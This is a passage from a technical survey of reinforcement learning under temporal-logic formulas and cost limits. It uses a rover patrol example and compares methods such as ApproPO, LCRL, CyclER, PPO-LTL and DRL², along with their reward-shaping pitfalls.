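The policies became stable after a median of two stages. The algorithm still permits an error of 0.25 at stage 2, so the theorem doesn't explain this early success. Some of the benchmarks are also weak tests. The best probability for Zeroconf is listed as 0.00, so no policy could have done noticeably worse. The best probability is 1 on six of the nine benchmarks, and some of those may have many optimal policies. CSMA and Pacman are more informative, and the learned policies came within 0.01 of the best value on both.

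The bounds converged much more slowly than the policies. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds only began to close at about stage 16. A user who didn't know the correct answer would have had to keep training long after the policy stopped improving. Even then, the bounds are valid only if the current guess for $p_{\min}$ is no higher than its true value.

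In principle the method extends to all of LTL. Maximising the satisfaction probability amounts to maximising the probability of reaching a state from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Whether a product state qualifies depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. A program that learns a model could therefore find these states from the transitions it has learned and treat them as the target. If it used the end state of Hahn and colleagues instead, it would again need a value of $\lambda$ that depends on the unknown probabilities. The published experiments cover only reachability, and Palasamudram and colleagues leave to future work a version that, like LCRL, needs no model.

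## Requiring a formula and cost limits together

The patrol formula $\Box\Diamond a \wedge \Box\Diamond b$ doesn't limit the rover's energy use, and a rover given only an energy limit could meet it by staying at the dock. To require both the formula and the limit, a designer can work on the product MDP, where each state also records progress on the formula. If a finite run is enough to determine whether the formula holds, its satisfaction becomes one more entry in the measurement vector.

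### Satisfaction as a measurement

For $\Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond b)$, "visit A and then B", one extra bit in the state was enough to turn a lower bound on the satisfaction probability into a linear constraint. The automaton supplies this memory for other formulas that a finite run can settle, together with the time left if there is a deadline. The program records $z^{\varphi}_i = 1$ at the step where the automaton first enters its accepting state, and 0 at every other step, so without discounting

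$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i z^{\varphi}_i \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] = \Pr(\pi \models \varphi).$$

Suppose the rover has 300 steps to visit A and then B. The ridge route succeeds in 95% of episodes and uses 12 units of energy on average. The valley route succeeds in 60% and uses 4 units. The designer requires success in at least 80% of episodes and an average of at most 9 units, which neither route achieves. If the rover takes the ridge with probability $p$, the two limits are

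$$0.60 + 0.35\,p \ge 0.80, \qquad 4 + 8\,p \le 9,$$

so any $p$ between 0.571 and 0.625 meets both.

ApproPO can find such a lottery without modification. In each round, the reward is a bonus for completing the formula minus a penalty per unit of energy. The ridge is the best response when the bonus exceeds the penalty for about 22.9 units of energy, and the valley is best when the bonus is smaller, so the weights move back and forth across that value. The convergence proof requires only a bound on the total measurement vector, which the 300-step limit provides in place of discounting. The designer should rescale energy first, since one unit otherwise counts as much as 100 percentage points of success.

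*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) solved the problem for known models and any number of LTL formulas. Given a lower bound on the probability of satisfying each formula, a linear program finds a policy that meets all the bounds, if one exists. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the policy may need both memory and randomisation. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) covers learning with time-bounded formulas. Its method maximises reward while keeping the satisfaction probability above a chosen threshold, given partial knowledge of the transitions.

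### Endless tasks and discounting

Nothing a rover does in a finite time proves that it will patrol forever. A program that knows which transitions are possible can instead look for accepting end components, which are groups of product states that contain an accepting state and in which the rover can keep moving forever by choosing suitable actions. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) turns a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula into a lower bound on the probability of reaching and staying in such a component.

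This substitution is unsafe under an energy limit. If the rover records its 1 on entering the component, it then uses the least energy by parking there. This still counts as a success, even though the rover has stopped patrolling. One remedy is to add an action that commits the rover to a fixed patrol policy inside the component, and to record the 1 when the rover takes that action.

The total energy of an endless patrol is infinite, so the limit has to apply to a rate. An agent can meet a limit on average energy per step by idling. If a round takes 20 steps and 10 units, the average is 0.5 units per step, but adding 980 idle steps that use no energy lowers it to 0.01. Idling doesn't help the agent meet a limit on energy per round. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) uses a similar per-round measure for known models. It guarantees that the formula is satisfied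 and minimises the expected average cost between consecutive visits to a surveillance target.

Discounting makes the totals finite, but it undercounts late successes and late energy use, just as it undercounts late crashes. Undercounting success is safe because the discounted measurement never exceeds the true satisfaction probability. But undercounting energy use means that a policy can meet a discounted budget and still drain the battery.

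Scores based on the number of accepting visits ignore delay, but they can be too high. The patrol that a rockfall is certain to end eventually has a score of 0.91, which would pass a threshold of 0.80.

### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, set no threshold. They take the set $\Pi_{\max}$ of policies with the highest satisfaction probability and look for the cheapest one:

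$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi_{\max}} \; J_\pi + w\, g_\pi .$$

Here $J_\pi$ is the expected cost before a run settles into its permanent behaviour, $g_\pi$ is the average cost per step after that, and $w \ge 0$ sets their relative importance.

Costs alone can fail to express what a designer wants, so a separate formula is needed. For example, suppose a computer can send a packet over one of two routes. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals it with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone. If the designer can only attach costs to "received" and "stolen", the second route has a lower expected cost only if "received" is assigned a higher cost than "stolen". With the formula "always be safe", the designer can select the second route directly, because the first never satisfies it.

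Their algorithm needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state, a known lower bound $\beta$ on the nonzero transition probabilities, and strictly positive costs. It then

1. samples every action on the order of $1/\beta$ times, to learn which transitions are possible, and finds the accepting end components,
2. plans the cheapest way to keep satisfying the formula inside each component,
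3. plans the cheapest route to the components, with a large penalty for never arriving,
4. joins these plans into one policy.

With high probability, the learned policy's satisfaction probability and cost are both within chosen errors of the optimum. The bound on the number of samples can grow with the fourth power of the accuracy required for satisfaction, so halving the allowed error in satisfaction probability can make the bound 16 times as large. The algorithm needed far fewer samples in practice. In a Pacman task, the theoretical requirement was about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the components, but Voloshin and colleagues had a good policy after 11 samples of each.

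The second step can produce policies that rarely visit the accepting state. In one example from Voloshin and colleagues, a two-step loop costs 4 per step but misses the accepting state, and a three-step loop visits it at a total cost of 18. A policy that takes the long loop once in every 100 loops satisfies the formula and costs about 4.03 per step. Taking the long loop less often always lowers the average cost, so no policy that satisfies the formula achieves the minimum. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can take exponentially long to complete a loop. They suggest adding a deadline to the formula or a cost that favours quick returns.

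This formulation also doesn't enforce an energy budget. The cost excludes energy used in runs that don't satisfy the formula. Satisfying the formula also takes absolute priority over saving energy, so a third route that succeeded in 95.1% of episodes and used 100 units would rank above the ridge route, which uses 12.

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) studies a similar problem with long-run average reward, again with a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. In one of its examples, repeating a single action is certain to satisfy the specification but may not earn the highest average reward.

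### A large fixed weight

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, want the policy with the highest discounted reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. Their method works with neural networks and continuous states. It replaces the satisfaction probability with the eventual-discounting value $V^{\varphi}$, which discounts only at accepting visits, and maximises

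$$R_\pi + \lambda V^{\varphi}_\pi$$

with a fixed weight $\lambda$.

A fixed weight fails for a threshold of 80%, because the best policy is then a lottery between two routes. It can work here because the target is the highest achievable value. In the two-route example, any bonus above 22.9 units of energy selects the ridge, and a larger bonus changes nothing. Shah and colleagues prove that a weight is large enough if

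$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ bound the reward per step and $\epsilon$ is a gap in $V^{\varphi}$ between the best policies and all others. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 0.01, the weight must exceed 10,000. The designer rarely knows the gap, and there may not be one. If policies can come ever closer to the best value, no finite weight may be enough.

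Shah and colleagues therefore tune the weight by hand. In one test, the agent had to keep visiting three coloured regions while avoiding a fourth, and earned rewards at scattered bonus regions. At weights of 100 and 200, it made no accepting visits and earned rewards of about 63 and 70. At 300 and 400, it made about two accepting visits per run and earned 37 and 34. Because the change is abrupt, a designer who starts with too low a weight sees no partial success to suggest raising it.

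Optimising the reward as well as the formula raised the reward from 27.4 to 45.3, while accepting visits fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0. The visits were counted over finite runs, so they indicate progress but do not measure the probability of satisfying the formula forever.

### Violations as costs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn formulas into the costs of a constrained MDP. Their method, PPO-LTL, extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The conversion from logic to cost works as follows:

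1. A program translates each rule into an LDBA, which runs alongside the agent as a monitor.
2. When a monitor detects a violation, it emits a cost with a weight chosen for that rule. A rule such as "eventually reach the goal" keeps its cost high until the agent reaches the goal.
3. The program adds up the costs at each step.

PPO-LTL then adjusts the policy and a multiplier for each cost limit, as RCPO and other primal–dual methods do.

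In Zones, a point robot moves among coloured regions under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO and 6.0% for PPO with multipliers but no formulas. With three training runs per method, these differences are within the noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that plain PPO cannot enforce the temporal rules but do not report how often PPO-LTL broke them.

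The results in CARLA, a driving simulator, look better at first:

| Method | Collision rate | Route completed | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 | 1.3% | 8.0 |
| PPO with multipliers, no formulas | 0.233 | 7.7% | 103.0 |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 | 7.7% | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 | 23.6% | 10.0 |
| Collision costs only, loose limit | 0.193 | 26.9% | 9.3 |

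The strict version has the lowest collision rate but almost 20 times as many collisions as plain PPO, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Its average cost was 0.25, well above its limit of 0.02. The variant without temporal rules, shown in the last row, completed at least as much of the route as PPO-LTL, though its results varied widely between runs. It is therefore uncertain whether the formulas help. They add little computing time, about 4% in Zones and 1% in CARLA.

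The multipliers give no guarantee about satisfaction probability. The convergence theorem shows that training approaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. For the cost limit, the neighbourhood's size includes the largest violation possible under any policy, so up to constant factors, that part of the theorem would hold for any sequence of policies, including one that always breaks the limit.

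Even meeting the limit would not ensure that the robot follows the rule. The theorem uses a discounted average cost per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a rule weight of 1, a single violation adds at most 0.01. A robot that hit a wall once in every run would meet a limit of 0.05 but break the rule "never hit a wall" every time. To control the probability of a violation, the designer would have to assign a cost of 1 to the first violation in each run and 0 to later ones, without discounting.

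The formulations give different answers in the two-route example, even if every algorithm finds its own optimum:

| Formulation | Share of ridge route | Success | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set: success at least 80%, energy at most 9 | 57% to 62.5% | 80% to 82% | 8.6 to 9 |
| Voloshin and colleagues: cheapest of the most reliable | 100% | 95% | 12 |
| Shah and colleagues, bonus above 22.9 | 100% | 95% | 12 |
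| Shah and colleagues, bonus below 22.9 | 0% | 60% | 4 |
| Constrained MDP: least energy, undiscounted failure cost at most 0.2 | 57% | 80% | 8.6 |

The last row shows the best case for PPO-LTL, where failure is penalized once per run. Only a method that accepts both thresholds can balance them. Prioritizing satisfaction suits a formula that must almost always hold, but a designer who chooses this should check afterwards whether the energy use is acceptable.

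### When requirements conflict

If the designer lowers the energy limit to 6 units, no mixture of the two routes can stay within it and still succeed in 80% of episodes. ApproPO can detect this because, when a success is worth 22.9 units of energy, both routes have a weighted violation of about 2.6 units, so every mixture of them breaks at least one limit.

The other methods behave differently when no policy can satisfy the formula. The algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues finds no accepting end component, which is a clear signal if $\beta$ is correct. In PPO-LTL, a cost that stays above its limit pushes the multiplier up to its ceiling. With the fixed weight of Shah and colleagues, the agent may collect reward and make no accepting visits. This also happens when the weight is too low, so the designer can't tell the two cases apart. Training once on the formula alone helps to distinguish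 them.

Two achievable formulas can also conflict. Etessami and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two probabilities selects one of the three actions, except at a tie. A designer who needs a probability of at least 0.3 for target 1 and at least 0.6 for target 2 has to mix the second and third.

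*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that can select such mixtures. The rule weights each objective's shortfall from its best value and minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights and no smoothing, the rule takes the third action 75% of the time and the second 25%. The probabilities are then 0.375 and 0.575, each 0.225 below its best value.

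Li and colleagues keep cost limits out of this trade-off, because if safety were just another objective, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. The limits have to apply during the optimisation, because the best policy within them may be worse on every objective than one that breaks them. Optimising without the limits and then removing the unsafe policies can therefore leave no useful policy. The analysis assumes that episodes have a fixed length and that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

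When a patrol is impossible, the relaxed product of Cai and colleagues lets the agent continue by moving the automaton as if it had read a different label, which incurs a violation cost. Keeping the relaxed automaton accepting takes priority over reducing this cost. The reward is a bonus at accepting states minus $\beta$ times the violation cost, where $\beta$ is now a penalty weight. A large $\beta$ discourages violations, but if it is too large relative to the bonus, the agent may abandon the patrol. The safe range for $\beta$ depends on transition probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

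Cai and colleagues tested this on a small grid where obstacles might block the way to one of three bases. The robot visited all three when the risk was low, but skipped the blocked base and continued with the rest of the task when the risk was high.

In the relaxed product, the automaton can always accept, so only a violation cost of zero shows that the robot satisfies the original formula. The relaxation also applies to safety clauses, so a rover could enter a forbidden area and merely incur a violation cost. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest using a standard automaton for the requirements that must hold and a relaxed one for the rest.

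## Learning when success is rarely observed

A reward is sparse if almost every episode ends without one. Suppose the rover has to make $k$ correct choices in a row, each from $m$ actions, and earns a reward only after the last choice. A rover that chooses at random succeeds in one episode out of $m^k$ on average. With four actions and ten choices, that is one in 1,048,576, so the chance of earning any reward in 1,000 episodes is about 0.1%. Until the first success, every return is zero, so the returns give an algorithm such as Q-learning no basis for ranking the actions.

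Both families of methods have this problem. A limit on crashes doesn't help the rover find the goal, and a formula usually yields a reward only after the rover has completed every part of it.

### Constraints that encourage exploration

ApproPO's reward in each round is a weighted sum of measurements, so a designer can make it less sparse by adding measurements. Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest two constraints for this purpose, one that spreads visits over the states and one that keeps the policy close to an expert's behaviour.

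In the ten-choice task, suppose the measurement vector has an entry for each stage, and the target set is a small ball around the expert's average visits to those stages. The weights then reward the rover for every stage it visits less often than the expert did. The first correct choice is therefore rewarded immediately, and random search finds it in about four episodes. If the rover reliably repeats what it has learned, it needs about 40 episodes to learn all ten choices. However, a policy tied closely to the expert cannot be much better than the expert.

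Spreading visits requires no expert. The weights favour cells the rover has rarely visited, and on an open grid it can often reach one with a few random moves from a familiar cell. But if those cells can only be reached through a long series of correct choices, the weights reward reaching them without showing the rover how to get there. In the rover experiment, the visit requirement didn't speed up learning, though the goal was easy to find without it. Miryoosefi and colleagues did not test the expert constraint.

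The convergence theorem assumes adequate exploration. If the learner never reaches the goal, the oracle's error $\varepsilon_0$ can be as large as the full value of reaching it, no matter how many rounds follow.

### Exploring before there is a reward

Miryoosefi and Jin point out that ApproPO has no polynomial bound on the number of samples. Their own method has one because its reward-free exploration phase replaces the oracle that ApproPO assumes with something an agent can build, at least in a small environment.

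Covering every possible weight vector costs surprisingly little. Exploring for $N$ known reward functions takes a number of episodes that grows only with $\log N$. A fine grid of weight vectors in $d$ dimensions has a number of points exponential in $d$, so its logarithm grows in proportion to $d$. The resulting bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{\min\{d,S\}\,H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

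episodes for $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$.

For the task with correct choices in a row, give the rover one state for each level of progress and one for failure. With a single measurement and an error of 0.1, the comparison with random search is as follows:

| Correct choices needed | Random search, episodes per success | Reward-free bound, episodes |
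|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 48 million |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 billion |
| 30 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 10 billion |

The bound is worse than random search for a short task, but it grows far more slowly as the task gets longer. It depends on the number of states, so it gives no useful limit for a rover that navigates by camera.

The same data should also work for planning with a formula that has a deadline, because the automaton is known in advance and a planner can combine it with the estimated environment without exploring again. If the formula has no deadline, the impossibility results for non-finitary formulas still apply.

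### What an automaton leaves unsolved

An automaton makes a long task easier to represent by dividing it into stages. For the task "visit A, then B, then C", written $\Diamond(a\wedge\Diamond(b\wedge\Diamond c))$, Hasanbeig and colleagues call each automaton state a "task divider". Once the rover has visited A, it only has to learn how to reach B. But the automaton has one accepting state, which the rover enters at C. The rover receives no reward until it first reaches that state, so before then it can't learn from reward that visiting A or B is progress.

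Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, identify sparse reward as the main obstacle to learning from LTL in larger environments. A reward that maximises a lower bound on the satisfaction probability can still be zero almost everywhere. Random exploration may reach several intermediate automaton states, but the agent cannot tell which are closer to success.

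How much a reward for each stage could help depends on how long the stages are. For ten correct choices among four actions, again assuming the rover reliably repeats the stages it has learned, the expected number of episodes is:

| Rewarded stages | Choices per stage | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 2 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 |

Adding even one reward halfway through makes the task about 500 times easier. A formula that specifies only the final goal doesn't provide this benefit, no matter how good the method is.

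### Giving each automaton state a value

Bagatella and colleagues' method, DRL², calculates how promising each automaton state is before the agent has ever succeeded. It treats the automaton as a Markov reward process, which is an MDP without actions. The method assumes a probability $K(b,b')$ of moving from automaton state $b$ to $b'$ and solves

$$V(b)=R(b)+\gamma(b)\sum_{b'}K(b,b')\,V(b').$$

As in eventual discounting, an accepting state has a reward of 1 and a discount factor such as 0.99, while other states have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1.

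Suppose the rover must visit A and then B without touching a rock on the way, and no cell belongs to both sites. The automaton has four states: start, A visited, finished and failed. DRL² initially gives equal probability to every transition the automaton allows from a given state. The process therefore stays in "A visited", finishes or fails with probability one third each. The finished state has value $1/(1-0.99)=100$ and the failed state has value 0, so "A visited" has value 50 and the start has value 25.

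The agent then earns an extra reward for each automaton transition,

$$\gamma(b')\,V(b')-V(b).$$

The rover receives a reward of 25 for reaching A, a reward of 49 for going on to reach B, and a penalty of 25 or 50 for hitting a rock, depending on the stage, so it gets useful feedback long before its first success.

DRL² deliberately starts from the optimistic assumption of equal transition probabilities and updates it with observed transitions. In the tabular experiments, the initial assumption had the weight of 1,000 imagined transitions from each automaton state. Estimating the probabilities from a random policy's behaviour would fail, because a policy that never reaches B would give every state a value of zero. Letting the agent choose its transitions would also fail, because eventual discounting ignores delay, so every state from which success is possible would be worth 100.

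Some automata have no failed state. For plain "A and then B", the assumed process always finishes eventually, so all its states have a value of 100 and the extra rewards vanish. Bagatella and colleagues fix this by adding an artificial failed state that every other state can reach.

They tested DRL² with Q-learning on deterministic grids and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and a two-legged runner. On the grids, its advantage grew with the length of the corridor or the number of zones to visit. In the corridor task, the rover with DRL² lost reward the first time it stepped outside, whereas a competing bonus for rarely visited automaton states discouraged stepping outside only after many such failures. The results on the robots were noisier. DRL² matched the stronger baselines on easy tasks and was likely to beat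 them on harder ones.

The method still needs random exploration to trigger an automaton transition occasionally. If reaching A takes ten correct choices, the first extra reward is as rare as before. Long chains of stages also weaken the early signal. With ten stages that can each fail, the assumed probabilities halve the value at every step back from the goal, so the first extra reward is about 0.1 and the last is 49. A tabular learner can use a reward of 0.1, but a neural network may not distinguish it from noise.

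### Rewarding progress along a path

LCRL's accepting frontier also makes some rewards more frequent, because it rewards the agent once per round for each accepting set. An agent patrolling two sites receives two rewards per round instead of one. Oura and colleagues argue that this is why learning was faster with their automaton, which has memory bits, than with one that has a single accepting set. The frontier doesn't make rewards more frequent for "A, then B, then C", because that task has only one accepting set.

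Cycle experience replay (CyclER), the reward-shaping part of the method by Shah and colleagues, covers such sequences too. Before training, a program lists every path through the automaton that leads from the start to an accepting state, and every path from one accepting state to the next, leaving out needless loops. After each episode, it does the following for every stretch of the run that ends at an accepting state or at the end of the episode:

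1. It compares the run with each listed path and pays $1/n$ for every transition on a path of $n$ transitions, but only the first time the run makes it.
2. It picks the path with the highest total.
3. It assigns that path's rewards to the steps at which the transitions occurred.

In a patrol of red, green and yellow regions, a run might visit red and then green before the episode ends. One listed path reaches all three regions at once and gives this run no reward. A second goes to red and then to green and yellow together, and gives it a reward of 1/2. The third visits red, green and yellow separately and gives it 2/3, so the program uses that one. The designer doesn't have to know in advance that the regions don't overlap.

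If distances are available, CyclER can also reward getting closer to the next region. Shah and colleagues used this version in two of their three tests. The table shows the average number of times the best policy found in training visited an accepting state in long test runs.

| Method | Three regions | Four zones | Two buttons, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Unshaped reward with counterfactual replay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
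| The same, trained on the formula alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Two rewards based on robustness scores | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agents in the second row learned to ignore the sparse reward for satisfying the formula and to collect a separate, more frequent reward for bonus regions or for avoiding hazards. In the first test they earned an average of 103.4 from this separate reward, against 45.3 for CyclER. Removing it helped in two tests, but not enough. In the last two columns, part of CyclER's lead comes from knowing the distances. The robustness methods also had that information, but their scores did not track the completion of several goals in any order.

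CyclER chooses a path only after the run ends, so it suits algorithms that learn from complete, recent episodes. Bagatella and colleagues list this as a limitation, since DRL² also works with algorithms that reuse old data.

### Replaying a move in other automaton states

Counterfactual replay does not change the reward. As with reward machines, it reuses each real move in every automaton state. LCER, which Cameron Voloshin and colleagues published in 2023, does this for LTL and is the replay method in the table above.

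Suppose the task is "A and then B", and the rover reaches B by chance without having visited A. The real run earns no reward, but in the replayed copy that starts from "A visited", the same move finishes the task and earns one. The rover can therefore learn how to reach B before it has ever found A. This doesn't work if B is behind a door that opens only after a visit to A, because no run can reach B without first visiting A.

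Bagatella and colleagues found the same pattern. LCER still performed well when the difficulty lay in the automaton, such as choosing the right jump, but it could not direct the agent to unexplored parts of the environment. It was also less effective on the simulated robots. Some replayed combinations of position and automaton state can never occur, but a neural network that generalises between examples may still learn from them. Replay and DRL² can be combined.

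### When nobody has written the stages down

All these methods need a formula that names the intermediate stages. DeepSynth (Hasanbeig et al., 2021) addresses tasks whose stages are unknown. It records the sequences of events in exploratory runs, synthesises a small automaton that fits them, and adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. This gives the agent the memory and the division into stages that a formula would have supplied.

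An automaton built from traces can only contain events that exploration has already produced. If no run has picked up the key, the automaton has no stage for that event. The automaton also describes what tends to happen in the environment, which may not be what the designer requires, so it is better suited to guiding exploration than to checking the finished policy.

### Gradients through a simulator

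When a robot's simulator can calculate derivatives, the learner can also use them to work out how a small change in an action would change the reward from the formula, as Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) do in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*.

In the parking example, a car moving at 10 m/s brakes with constant deceleration $a$, so it stops after $50/a$ metres. It must stop between 10 and 20 metres ahead and stay off the grass beyond. It succeeds if $a$ is between 2.5 and 5 m/s² and fails otherwise. Braking at 2.0 m/s² earns almost the same return as braking at 2.4 m/s², although 2.4 is much closer to success.

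To create a slope, Bozkurt and colleagues replace each true-or-false label with a probability. If a proposition holds when a signal $g$ is positive, its soft label is

$$h(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The automaton is then in several states at once, each with some probability, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of its accepting states. The program can differentiate this reward with respect to every action in the run. But the slope shrinks quickly with distance from the region. With the signal in metres, the soft label is 0.27 one metre outside the region, 0.007 at five metres and 0.00005 at ten, so most of the benefit depends on gradients precise enough to follow a very slight slope.

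The tests used four simulated robots. The cart had to stay below a speed limit, keep returning to the middle of its track, and bring the tip of its pole to two heights in order. The walking robots had to stay upright, reach a given speed and then stop. Each algorithm had 100 million steps and five runs. Returns lie between 0 and 1 and estimate the probability of satisfying the specification.

| Robot | With simulator gradients | Without them (PPO and SAC) |
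|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | all SAC runs and one PPO run failed |
| One-legged hopper | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | PPO needed all 100 million; one SAC run got stuck |
| Two-legged runner | above 0.9 | PPO stayed below the best return; SAC got stuck |
| Four-legged robot | near the best return, quickly | below the best return |

This lead requires both the soft labels and the algorithms that use gradients. PPO and SAC did no better with soft labels than with hard ones. With hard labels, the algorithms that use gradients mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, and they learned no reasonable policy for the runner or the four-legged robot. Every algorithm exceeded 0.9 with simplified formulas, which suggests that the difficulty came from the formulas and not from the robots.

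The method is limited to training in a differentiable simulator. A designer who can only run the physical robot has no derivatives to use.

### Collecting intermediate reward without finishing

Any reward for partial progress could lead the agent to settle for that progress instead of completing the task. Reward-free exploration and counterfactual replay avoid this risk because the final policy still maximises the original reward.

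DRL² relies on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Under ordinary discounting, extra rewards of the form $\gamma V(b')-V(b)$ add up to the same constant for every policy, so they cannot change which policy is best. This argument fails under eventual discounting for runs that never reach an accepting state, because their rewards are never discounted. The extra rewards in such a run add up to the value of its last stage minus the value of its first.

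In the earlier example, suppose the only way from A to B is a bridge that holds with probability 0.4. If it breaks, the rover falls on the rocks.

| Policy after reaching A | Satisfaction probability | Original return | Return with DRL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 0.4 | 40 | about 15 |
| Wait at A forever | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The shaped reward favours waiting here, as it would for any bridge that holds less than about half the time. As the agent records more crossings, the value of "A visited" falls towards 40 and the preference for waiting fades. But if the agent has stopped crossing, it records no new crossings and the preference remains.

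This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bagatella and colleagues, which applies to an optimal policy for the shaped reward only if that policy's runs keep visiting accepting states. They note that this condition can fail in a random environment whose automaton has a failed state, but that it held in the tasks they tested. In a risky environment, a designer can use DRL² to find the first successes and then continue training on the original reward.

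Frontier rewards never penalise failure, so they give the rover no reason to wait at A, but they can still make a dead end attractive. Suppose site A is one move away, in a pit that the rover cannot leave, while another route leads to a patrol that reaches a new site every 50 moves. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Oura and colleagues used, the pit is worth 0.95 and the endless patrol 0.08. At 0.99, the patrol is worth 1.53 and the pit 0.99. As with LCRL, a high enough discount factor always rules out policies that never satisfy the formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues also allow LCRL to discount only at rewarded steps, which removes the penalty for long gaps between rewards.

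CyclER limits this incentive by rewarding each transition only once until the run reaches an accepting state. A rover that shuttles between red and green collects a total reward of 2/3, however long it continues. A patrol that goes on forever with probability $p$ has a value of at least about $100p$ if the discount factor at accepting visits is 0.99. The dead end therefore has the higher value only if $p$ is below about 0.7%, and this threshold shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for the shaped reward is approximately optimal for the formula.

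A less obvious problem is that soft labels can reward a robot that never satisfies the specification. A robot that must visit A repeatedly, but hovers five metres outside it forever, gets a small amount of credit at every step. With discount factors of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.9999 elsewhere, its return is 0.40, although the satisfaction probability is 0. Bozkurt and colleagues give a bound on this kind of error, which is also about 0.40 here. But their proof discounts the waiting steps by the smaller factor, so the bound fails when the larger factor is closer to 1. For example, raising the larger factor to 0.99999 increases the return to 0.87.

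They acknowledge that the reward is correct only if soft labels are exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold, and they rely on rounding in the computer's arithmetic for this. Rounding happens only when the signal is far from zero. A steeper curve reduces the error but also flattens the slope that the method needs. Their tests also compute returns from soft labels, so a designer should evaluate the trained policy again with the original true-or-false labels.

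## Avoiding unsafe states while the policy is learning

On a physical rover, exploration causes real crashes. Neither ApproPO nor basic LCRL limits how many happen during training. Unless the designer specifies which cells are dangerous, the rover must enter a cell before either algorithm can learn that it is dangerous.

### How the two algorithms learn about rocks

ApproPO updates its weights using the estimate $\hat{\mathbf z}_t$ from episodes the rover has already driven, so the weight on crashes rises only after a policy has crashed too often. In the earlier example with a careful and a fast policy, the weights start at $(1,0)$, and the first two rounds both produce the fast policy.

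If a designer starts from $(0,1)$ instead, the first ten rounds produce the careful policy. But the weights determine only the reward that each round trains for. Within a round, the reinforcement learning algorithm still tries actions freely and learns the penalty for hitting a rock by hitting one. The theorem of Miryoosefi and colleagues doesn't cover these exploratory episodes, because it applies only to the average of the policies that the rounds return.

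LCRL has an even weaker signal. When the rover hits a rock, the automaton enters a sink and the rover gets no reward then or later, so the Q-learning target is 0. If all estimates start at 0, the update changes nothing. The move onto the rock keeps the same value as every move that hasn't yet led to a reward, so until its first success the rover doesn't learn to avoid a rock it has already hit.

Lim and colleagues added a negative reward for entering a sink at Victoria crater, which lowers the estimated value of an action after it causes one crash. However, a table has a separate entry for each combination of cell, automaton state and action. If a rock has four neighbouring cells and the automaton has three live states, the rover could therefore crash into the rock 12 times, unless the program replays each crash in the other automaton states.

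*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) describes the same limitation in a related method. The reward penalises violations of the formula, but the agent still has to explore the automaton's trap state to learn. Li and Belta therefore add a control barrier function, which constrains the robot's motion to keep it inside a chosen safe set. This requires a known model of the robot's motion, but not of the rest of its environment.

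### Counting violations over many episodes

Work on constrained MDPs often bounds two totals over training: the regret against the best permitted policy and the violation of the limits. The violation bound depends on how it treats episodes that stay below the limit. If $C(\pi_t)$ is the crash probability of the policy in episode $t$ and the limit is 0.2, the two common totals are

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(C(\pi_t)-0.2\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^T \max\{0,\;C(\pi_t)-0.2\}.$$

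In the signed total on the left, careful episodes offset fast ones. Suppose the rover repeats the pattern fast, careful, careful for 3,000 episodes. The fast policy exceeds the limit by 0.2 and the careful one stays 0.1 below it, so the signed total is 0. The total on the right is 200 and keeps growing as the pattern continues.

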